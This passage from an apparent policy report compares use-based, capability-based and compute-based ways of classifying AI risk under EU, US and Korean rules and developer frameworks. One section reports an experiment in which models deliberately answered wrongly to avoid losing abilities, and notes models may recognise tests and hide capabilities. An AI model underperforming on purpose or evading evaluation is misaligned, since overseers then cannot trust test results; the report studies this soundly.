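The ranker meets none of the four conditions. Scoring applicants is more than a procedural task, and no recruiter has completed an assessment that the ranker could improve or check. Ranking is also more than preparation, because it evaluates each applicant. Even if the ranker met one of the conditions, it would still be high-risk because it uses personal data to judge people's suitability for a job.

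A tool that ranks job applicants is still high-risk if a recruiter reads the list and can overrule it. The European Commission reasons that human involvement can't change what a system is for, so it can't take the system out of a listed use. Human oversight is a duty that comes with high-risk status, so a provider can't avoid that status by promising oversight. The human's role matters only as evidence about the system's task, for example by showing that the software only refines a decision a person has already made. In the draft's own example of a ranking tool, recruiters keep full discretion, but the scores are a primary input and could push women or disabled applicants down the list.

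The reformatter also starts out as a listed use, because the Commission broadly interprets the words about analysing and filtering applications, but the filter then exempts it. The draft is slightly unclear about which condition applies, because it describes a tool that organises CVs as performing a narrow procedural task, which is condition (a), but cites the paragraph for condition (d). The result is the same either way, because a provider needs only one of the conditions.

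The provider of the reformatter has to write down why the exemption applies, including why the tool doesn't profile anyone, and register the tool in an EU database before selling it. In 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this registration, but legislators kept it. If a national authority later finds that the provider misclassified the tool to avoid the rules, it can demand full compliance and impose a fine.

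Small changes to the reformatter could make it high-risk. It would lose the exemption if it labelled some CVs "less useful" or hid them from recruiters. The company could not avoid this by selling the ranking function as a second module. The Commission treats linked systems as one system when their joint output materially influences a decision, and it applies the same principle to AI agents that work together. A procedural module remains exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed the part that influences decisions.

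The exemption assumes that the reformatter works well. If it regularly failed to recognise foreign degrees and left them out of the standard layout, recruiters searching for a degree would not find those applicants, even though the software had not scored or ranked anyone. The classification would miss this risk, and the provider might not discover the fault, because the duties to test for bias and accuracy apply only to high-risk systems.

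### How to tell what a provider intends

Classification under Annex III depends on what the provider intends the system to be used for when it goes on the market. That purpose is usually clear for a specialised recruitment product. A general assistant that can write poems, summarise contracts and rank CVs has no single purpose, and its provider would prefer not to take on high-risk duties for every customer.

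Under the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose will be deemed to include those uses, which makes it high-risk. This applies especially when a high-risk use is feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Forbidding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising or examples encourage it. For example, a system would be high-risk if the company's terms banned recruitment decisions but its promotional video showed a manager using the system to shortlist applicants.

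The Commission has therefore made a use-based test depend partly on capability. A chatbot that can't make sense of a CV has no feasible use in ranking CVs, but a stronger one does, so its provider has to exclude that use explicitly. The ability to write malware still wouldn't make the chatbot high-risk, because Annex III doesn't list writing malware.

It is uncertain whether a court would accept this reading. The Act determines intended purpose from the provider's materials and treats reasonably foreseeable misuse separately. A provider could argue that not mentioning recruitment does not show an intention to support it. The Commission's best answer is that someone who sells a tool for every kind of office work intends it for recruitment, which is a kind of office work. Otherwise, providers could avoid the rules most easily by marketing their tools vaguely.

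Clear exclusions create a different problem. Suppose the provider has ruled out recruitment in all its materials, but an employer uses the assistant to rank applicants anyway. Under Article 25, a party that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, so the employer may become responsible for technical documentation on a system it did not build. The original provider would normally have to help, but under the amended text in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it doesn't have to hand over the documentation if it clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. A small employer might have no realistic way to comply, and might not know that it had become a provider.

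### The new timetable and the argument about it

Few of these high-risk duties apply yet. The Annex III duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 and the Annex I duties a year later. The amending regulation, dated 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, postponed the Annex III duties to 2 December 2027 and the Annex I duties to 2 August 2028. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* points out that the Commission issued its detailed guidance in the same week that the dates moved.

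Under the transition rule that the European Commission described in May, high-risk systems already on the market before the cut-off date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. Raposo had already criticised the Act for overregulation and for demanding too much of high-risk systems, and the delay leaves most of those demands in place. The amendment's text largely supports Raposo's assessment of the changes to classification. Legislators added three paragraphs to Article 6, all about the product-safety route, and left the four filter conditions and the profiling rule unchanged.

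Defenders of the delay argue that companies lacked the technical standards they needed. A company that follows a harmonised standard (a technical standard the EU has officially recognised) can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. Without one, it has to work out what a phrase like "appropriate accuracy" means. According to the European Parliament, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. The bodies missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management for AI providers, appeared in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

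Missing standards are a good reason to postpone duties, since a company can't follow a standard that doesn't exist. But Raposo's complaint about the categories would stand even if every standard were ready on time, because a standard can explain how to test a CV ranker for bias but won't settle whether a general assistant is a CV ranker, or whether Annex III lists the right uses.

### Use-based rules in the United States and South Korea

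The US government also classifies AI by use, alongside its security ratings. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies. The memorandum defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to services, health, safety or critical infrastructure. As in the EU, a system can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

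The memorandum also lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, including screening people for federal jobs. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing if the system's output isn't a principal basis for the decision. For high-impact uses, an agency must test the system before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and give affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place. They are supposed to stop using a system that falls short, unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver.

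A federal agency that used the CV ranker would therefore give it two unrelated labels. The ranker would be moderate-impact for security if the agency followed NIST's working assumption. It would presumably be high-impact under the memorandum, because it affects who gets a job.

In the US, the agency deploying the system makes this judgement about a particular use, while in the EU the provider makes it about a product. The American approach suits general-purpose assistants better, because the agency knows what it is using the assistant for. The judgement is also easier to dispute, since officials can always say that the software's output was one consideration among several. In their 2024 inventories, which still used the previous administration's labels, federal agencies reported 2,133 uses of AI and marked 351 of them, about one in six, as affecting rights or safety.

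M-25-21 doesn't bind private employers, but some state laws do. Under an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect on 1 January 2026, employers may not use AI in recruitment, promotion, dismissal and similar decisions if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group, and may not use postcodes as a stand-in for one. They must also tell workers and applicants when they use AI for these purposes. The law has no tiers and no exemption for procedural tools, so it could cover the faulty reformatter that drops foreign degrees, if the effect were discrimination by national origin. But employers don't have to prove anything before they start using the software, so enforcement may begin only after applicants have been harmed.

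South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU model. It defines high-impact AI as systems that may significantly affect or endanger life, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields. These include energy, drinking water, health care, transport, the assessment of schoolchildren, and decisions such as hiring and lending. Operators have to check in advance whether their system qualifies, and they can ask the science ministry to confirm. A provider unsure about the CV tool can therefore get an official opinion, whereas a European provider decides for itself and risks a later correction. The Korean government has promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines, which are modest by EU standards at up to 30 million won. The act also has a separate rule for systems trained with very large amounts of compute, so it too doesn't classify by use alone.

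### The case for classifying by use

People who favour use-based rules point out that one model can serve thousands of purposes. The same language model can suggest a better opening line for a cover letter and rank the people who sent the letters. If regulators rated the model itself, they would have to treat both uses alike, and would either overregulate the writing aid or underregulate the ranking. Rating each use lets regulators apply duties to the uses that can hurt people.

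Supporters of classifying by use also argue that software violates rights mainly through decisions, because a score in a database harms nobody until an employer, a bank or a benefits office acts on it. The European Commission justifies the recruitment category in this way, and its reasons apply however capable the software is. Hiring is the main way into the labour market, applicants depend on it for their livelihoods, and employers know far more than applicants about how the choice is made.

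The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is good evidence that a simple system can contribute to serious harm. The tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments, which drove many into debt. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. One of the authority's tools was a model that scored applications for risk and used Dutch citizenship as one of its indicators. The model was far simpler than today's language models. It would have passed a test for dangerous capabilities, and its training compute would have been negligible by current standards. A use-based rule would have applied because the system helped decide who received public benefits.

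Use-based rules do not always cover simple software, however. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, unlawfully claimed debts from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. Its central step was ordinary arithmetic that spread a person's annual income evenly over the year and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight. The European Commission notes that not every automated decision-making system meets the Act's definition of AI, which requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs. A scheme like Robodebt would probably fall outside the Act, even though Annex III lists that kind of use. If harm comes from decisions, it is hard to justify limiting the rules to software that infers.

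Use-based rules have a more serious weakness when the person causing harm doesn't intend to declare the use. An employer that buys a CV ranker is an identifiable business with a reason to obey the law, unlike a fraudster who uses a general assistant to write convincing scam messages. The assistant's provider never intended that use. Annex III doesn't list fraud, and listing it would be odd because no provider would present a product as suitable for it.

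### Whether safety can be a property of a model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that even this kind of misuse is a poor reason to regulate the model. Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks the reader into opening a malicious link or attachment. The text may be indistinguishable from an honest marketing message, and the harm comes from the link. A model asked only to write the text lacks the information to tell the two apart. If its developer trains it to refuse, it will turn away honest marketers, while a fraudster can leave the suspicious details out of the request. They compared trying to build a model that no one can misuse to trying to build a computer that no one can use for bad things.

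Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model. Email providers can scan for malicious links, and browsers can block known scam sites, whether a person or a model wrote the message. They still wanted developers to test models, but thought developers should use the tests to give defenders early warning of what attackers may soon be able to do, rather than to certify that a model is safe.

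Their argument only partly supports the EU's approach. They share Annex III's premise that a model's effects depend on its setting. But the defences they recommend, such as spam filters, are unrelated to a provider's intended purpose, and a phishing campaign wouldn't trigger Article 6. Someone could therefore accept their argument and still think that a list of high-risk uses does little against criminals.

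They developed this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did. On that view, institutions have time to adapt, and governments should make society more resilient instead of trying to control what models can do. Their critics mostly dispute the timing. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves extremely fast, suggests that dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has built defences outside the models. In a joint essay in November 2025, people from both camps agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed a strong form of general AI in the near future. The 2024 argument therefore depends partly on a forecast of how soon that will happen.

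Another objection, which doesn't rely on any forecast, is that governments license explosives themselves even though their safety also depends on context, such as whether they are used in a quarry or near a crowd. They do so because a seller can't verify what each buyer intends, and one bad buyer could do too much damage to leave to defences at the scene. The phishing example is convincing partly because a single scam email does limited harm and a filter can stop it. If a model could give a novice working instructions for a biological weapon, the harm would still depend on who asked and why, but there would be no equivalent of a spam filter to catch the result.

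## Classifying by what a model can do

If no filter could catch a misuse, safeguards have to be in place before anyone attempts it. A capability threshold requires them once a model has the dangerous ability or tests can no longer rule it out.

The wording about ruling out matters because the evidence is often ambiguous. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes two early cases. In 2025 OpenAI applied the stricter safeguards to GPT-5 without definitive evidence that the model could give novices meaningful help with a known biological threat. Anthropic had made a similar precautionary decision about Claude Opus 4 a few months earlier. Applying safeguards before there is proof leads to fewer misses but more false alarms.

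The approach dates from 2023. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers test models for dangerous abilities, and for any tendency to use them, before deciding whether to continue training a model or release it. Anderljung and colleagues argued for similar regulation in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Anthropic published the first company framework that September, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones.

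### Three developers' frameworks

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds, for known and for novel weapons | High and Critical | One level |
| Cyberattacks | None | High and Critical | One level |
| AI research done by AI | One threshold | High and Critical | Two levels |
| Other | Sabotage by a misaligned model | Several areas under study, with no set levels | Harmful manipulation, and early work on models that undermine human control |
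| What a crossing requires | Specific protections at the lower biology threshold, and mostly plans and published arguments above it | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | Stronger security for the weights, and a documented case before release that the risk is acceptable |

The three companies agree most about the lower biology level. Their wording differs, but each describes a model that gives people with modest training or resources substantial help towards a weapon that could kill very many people.

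OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ much more on cyberattacks. OpenAI rates a model High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or can automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Google DeepMind asks whether a model gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could meet OpenAI's definition without meeting Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI's is based on what the model can do and Google DeepMind's on what would happen as a result.

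Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. An earlier version mentioned cyberattacks without defining a threshold, and the company dropped the category in February 2026. In April, two models attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 runs. OpenAI rated the model High, added safeguards and set up a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs, but because Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, it did not require any safeguards in response, and any the company added would have been voluntary.

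Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to cross the threshold for AI research. Either the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI could double the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings what would normally take two. If normal progress multiplies a model's effective scale by 9 in a year (3 times the computing power and 3 times the efficiency), a doubled pace would multiply it by 81.

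In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A document about Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, stated that this model had probably not met it, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Both can be true, because one judgement is about a model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But if a threshold depends on a company's forecast, a tester can no longer check it by examining one model. An outside evaluator had already thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an earlier warning line, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

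### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy. It now keeps two lists, one of what it plans to do on its own and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't commit to following the second unilaterally. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued, it says, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

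The two lists differ most for the more dangerous abilities. For novel weapons, the industry list would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the research institute RAND, a level meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to help policymakers prepare for the most worrying threats.

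Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that cross the AI research threshold. In the first, it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it will delay as needed to match them. If several companies are closely matched and one of them is careless, neither promise applies, and Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

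GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, gave the change qualified support because it thought a company should be honest about its constraints rather than keep commitments it won't follow. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. These views are compatible, since a promise may be unrealistic and still have influenced people. The change makes the thresholds less useful as a classification, because a model can now be in a high tier without a fixed consequence. Anthropic was not alone in looking at its rivals, as OpenAI's framework also lets the company take other developers' behaviour into account when it assesses risk.

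### The risk tiers in the EU code of practice

The EU has made capability thresholds part of its rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Providers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter requires them to define "systemic risk tiers".

A provider has to define tiers for each systemic risk it identifies. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, though the provider may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The provider also has to explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, leave a safety margin for error, and estimate when its models will reach the next tier. If tiers don't suit a risk, it can use other criteria and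 explain why.

Every signatory of the code has to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each company decides where its tiers begin, so two companies could follow the code and still rate identical models differently, but neither could leave out any of the four risks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic has cyber risk tiers in a separate compliance document, although its voluntary policy has no cyber threshold.

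### A "Critical" rating for cyberattacks

A model can qualify for OpenAI's highest cyber rating, Critical, in either of two ways. The first is to find and exploit, without human help, previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that early results were too strong to rule out Critical. It had rated no earlier model above High.

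On 1 December 2026 the UK government's testing body published results for GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), the network had stronger security than the one used in April and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

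| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and its chief executive had expected it to hold out much longer. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical.

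The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results don't apply to the versions the public can use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Switching off safeguards is reasonable when testing what a model can do. The other two conditions are more of a problem, because a well-defended company would have people watching for intruders, and an intruder would not normally get a head start.

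The result is relevant mainly to OpenAI's second definition. A test on one simulated company, however secure, can't show that a model could break into many critical systems in the real world. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test of the older model, reported more modest results. The model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but the paper reported no successful attack on a fully hardened one. The two testers used different targets, and "hardened" has no standard meaning, so a model's rating can depend on which tester's targets it attacks.

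Both models were released despite a Critical rating. OpenAI introduced monitoring of everything GPT-6 Astra does during a task, including its written reasoning, and an alignment check that the model must pass before staff can use it. The company also trained the model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through, and an attacker can try more than once, so the monitoring matters as much as the refusals.

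### Anthropic's two biology thresholds

Anthropic's lower threshold concerns known chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with potentially catastrophic results. The required protections include filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model's weights.

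The company has treated its leading models as having crossed this threshold since Claude Opus 4. It provisionally kept that classification for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in April 2026, and for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. In April it also admitted that the threshold was too vague for anyone to be confident whether a given model had crossed it.

The higher threshold concerns novel weapons, and its wording caused more trouble. Until May 2026 it applied to a model that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts, to make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. In its April report on Opus 4.7, Anthropic conceded that many models already gave significant help in the literal sense. It still judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, because it thought a literal reading missed the danger it was worried about.

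Anthropic changed the wording in May. A model now crosses the higher threshold if it can substitute for the rare experts whose absence is the main obstacle to developing such weapons. It must enable a well-funded team to complete the entire project, from design to deployment, when the team would otherwise have needed to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold.

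The new text is more precise about what the model has to contribute, and it is stricter in one respect, since it covers weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 as well as worse ones. But it requires the model to replace a leading specialist, which is much harder than giving significant help, so a model that crossed the old threshold on a literal reading could be well short of the new one. The revision may well describe the danger better, as Anthropic maintains. But because of it, the April and November judgements used different standards, so comparing them can't show how much closer the models came to the threshold between those months.

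### The case for rating the model

Supporters of capability thresholds point out that a general model has no single purpose. A company that sells a coding assistant intends it for writing software, but according to Jackson and colleagues, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. That November, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. Neither the provider's intended purpose nor the customer's data would have revealed that the model could carry out a cyberattack.

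An ability can also carry over into every product built on a model. A model that can write attack software may be inside a benefits chatbot, a language tutor and a travel planner, sold by companies that know little about computer security. The developer can test the model once and put safeguards in it for all of them, so that each company doesn't have to discover the same danger for itself. But testing the model rather than each product can cause false alarms, because a product may give its users no practical way to reach the dangerous ability.

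The most important argument for classifying by capability is that some harms are so large that regulators shouldn't wait for them to happen. Legislators often list sensitive uses after something has gone wrong, as it did with the Dutch childcare benefits. That is tolerable when the victims can be identified and at least partly compensated, but waiting for an engineered epidemic would be terrible. Anderljung and colleagues argued in 2023 that waiting was unsafe because dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, developers find it hard to prevent misuse of a released model, and models can spread widely. A test before release is one of the few ways to get evidence of such a danger before anyone is harmed.

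This argument applies only to abilities that could do enormous damage, and those are the ones the companies list. It gives no reason to stop checking how an employer uses a mediocre model to rank job applicants. It also depends on tests being able to detect a dangerous ability before criminals do.

### What a failed test can prove

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, rank three kinds of evidence about capability by how faithful and costly they are. Training compute is the least faithful and least costly, followed by scores on general benchmarks, then tests for particular dangerous abilities. Even these last tests are immature. Bommasani and colleagues observed in 2025 that there was no rigorous science of AI evaluation.

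Chance alone limits what a tester can conclude. Suppose a model makes 20 independent attempts at a dangerous task and fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the probability of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A model that has never succeeded in the test could therefore have a true success rate as high as about 14%. (This is a one-sided 95% bound; the upper end of a two-sided interval is about 17%.) At that rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, a tester would need 299 runs without a success. At $168 a run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra, that would cost about $50,000. A large developer can afford this for a computer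 simulation, but nobody can run 299 laboratory trials for each new model.

Published figures don't always account for the uncertainty that comes from a small number of runs. Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6 with a success rate below 5% on the network attack used in April because it failed all ten runs, but at 95% confidence the true rate could have been as high as 26%. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which implies a true rate of at least 78% at the same confidence level and under the same test conditions. Testers can therefore show that a model has an ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one, which is a good reason for developers to act when they can't rule an ability out.

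These calculations also assume that the tester got the model to perform as well as it could. This is called elicitation, and it involves, for example, giving the model good tools, clear instructions and enough computing time. The AI Security Institute ran its earlier network tests with a limit of 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving as it reached that limit, and the institute expected it to do better with more. A model that fails a test may therefore succeed with ten times as many tokens, which a state intelligence service could pay for.

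A model may also fail before it reaches the part of the test that matters. Mythos Preview couldn't complete a simulated attack on industrial control equipment because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first. The institute warned that this didn't show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. In its first policy, Anthropic tried to manage such uncertainty with fixed rules about how much computing power to use for elicitation and how large a safety margin to keep. In 2024 it replaced them with a general requirement to match the effort expected of real attackers, because it thought the science was too immature to specify an exact margin.

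### Models that behave differently in tests, and missing tests

A model may also recognise a test and hide what it can do. In 2024 Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI, gave several models documents indicating that a high score in arithmetic would lead their developers to remove some of their abilities. Some of the models then deliberately gave wrong answers. The experiment shows that a capable model can get a low score, but not that models hide dangerous abilities in practice, because arithmetic is harmless and the researchers created the incentive. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations of its analysis that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

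This problem makes even straightforward results hard to interpret. Anthropic ran trials in which people with some expertise planned a biological project with and without a model's help. Claude Opus 4 improved their scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, just below Anthropic's preset warning threshold of 2. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. It may have been less capable, or it may have recognised the trial and underperformed. The difference may also have been chance, because the trials were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the results do not establish a steady trend towards the threshold or a retreat from it.

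Developers can only test for dangers that someone has thought of, and they tend to choose the ones that are easy to test. In biology, most tests measure knowledge and planning. Few accepted tests measure whether a model helps with the later, physical stages of making a weapon, which are the main obstacle for most people. Companies' frameworks also cover different dangers. Meta's has a threshold for large-scale fraud, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's do not. If abilities can emerge unexpectedly, that is a good reason to test models early, but it also means a fixed list of tests will miss some of them.

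### Test scores and 153 novices in a laboratory

Test scores can overstate danger as well. Human experts score about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology laboratories. According to Anterola and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 scored about 35% in mid-2025 and GPT-5 about 41%, and the best model had reached 52% by April 2026. Someone who saw only these scores might expect the 2025 models to make a novice a competent virologist.

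Hong and colleagues tested that expectation in a laboratory and published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025 for a series of laboratory tasks that resembled parts of a virology project. About 5% of the group with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the group without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

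The trial is good evidence against assuming that a model can make a novice dangerous just because it scores well on a written test. Much laboratory work depends on manual skill and on noticing when something has gone wrong, and a written test measures neither. An earlier study by RAND also found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with AI and those they wrote without it.

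But the researchers could have missed a moderate benefit, because so few people in either group finished the core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a combined analysis suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Within that range, AI could lower the chance of success, leave it unchanged or more than double it.

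The trial also tested models that are now well over a year old. Such trials take months to run and longer to publish, so they usually describe models that developers have already replaced. Anthropic had to decide whether to apply stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before the trial began. In hindsight, the protections it applied may not have been needed against novices, a possibility the company accepted when it chose to act without proof.

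### Deriving thresholds from expected harm

Jackson and colleagues complain that many cyber thresholds rest on capability tests alone and have only a weak connection to evidence about real attacks. In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues proposed a remedy for misuse. They would start from the harm that society is willing to accept and work back to the capability at which a model would cause it. Koessler and colleagues had recommended using estimates of risk in this way, and Murray and colleagues had supplied the method, which compares the expected yearly harm from each type of attack with and without AI:

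ΔE[H] = Σ (N × P × h with AI − N × P × h without AI)

Here N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a successful attempt.

Anterola and colleagues then multiply the harm with AI by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 when anyone can use the model through a public service, lower when only vetted customers or the developer's own staff can, and potentially higher when anyone can download the weights. The classification therefore depends partly on the system and its users, so the same model can be acceptable for internal use and unacceptable as a public product.

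For cyberattacks, they started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculated that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. They compared this with a limit of $1 billion, taken from Californian law. To stay below that limit, a developer would have to reduce the model's effective exposure to 1/68 of public access, or about 1.5%.

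The researchers say that almost every number in this calculation, apart from the total cost of cybercrime, is their own assumption. Nearly three-quarters of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defences outside the model to work best against these crimes, but the researchers made no allowance for better defences. If defenders prevented all the added harm from common crimes, $18 billion would remain, still far above the limit.

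The limit itself is harder to defend. In California's law, $1 billion is the damage from a single incident, but here it is a yearly total for the whole world. Since $1 billion is 0.2% of $500 billion, any tool that made the world's cybercriminals 0.2% more productive would reach the limit, and a good translation program might do that.

Anterola and colleagues base their proposed cyber threshold on completed attacks rather than on the dollar figures. They would require stronger safeguards once a model completes the entire April network attack within a fixed budget, with a lower confidence bound on its success rate above zero. They intended this to prevent a single noisy result from deciding whether a model meets the threshold, but the bound they chose is above zero whenever a model succeeds at least once, so in practice one success is enough. The rule is still sensible, because one complete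 attack shows that the model can do it. Their plan also has higher levels for models that find new flaws on their own or break into well-defended targets, and the December results belong there.

For biology, they concluded that nobody can yet calculate a threshold. Besides the lack of past cases, no existing test is at once widely accepted, hard enough to still distinguish between models, and broad enough to cover an entire attack. Their estimates for each stage would have to come from experts' judgement. For AI research, they proposed a threshold based on speed rather than an estimate of harm. A model would cross it if it caused AI to progress at least five times faster than the existing trend for at least three months.

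## Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Lawmakers usually rely on training compute when they want some duties to start before anyone can test a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26.

Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used to train AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. One chip would need about a thousand years to perform 10^25 operations, so a company needs thousands of them to do so in a few months.

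### Why lawmakers count operations

A developer can estimate its training compute in advance because it has to decide how large the model will be, how much data to use and how many chips to book. The calculation takes little work and doesn't require agreement on what counts as a dangerous ability. Because computing power is expensive, a compute threshold also tends to spare small companies. A developer could stay below the threshold by using less compute, but with the same methods it would produce a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator wants.

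Compute has also tracked capability. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular relationships in which a language model gets better at predicting the next piece of text as its training compute rises. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) show this pattern for 231 models in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a report written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, though it doesn't represent the Commission's position. They also point out that compute predicts average performance over many tests much better than performance on a single task. This is a drawback for a safety rule, because lawmakers often worry about one particular ability, such as helping someone make a weapon.

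### The 6ND estimate

A rule of thumb gives the training compute of most language models:

C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). The training program then calculates how to adjust the parameters to improve the prediction, which takes about four more. The total is about six operations per parameter per token.

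Applied to three well-known models, the rule gives:

Llama 3 70B: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

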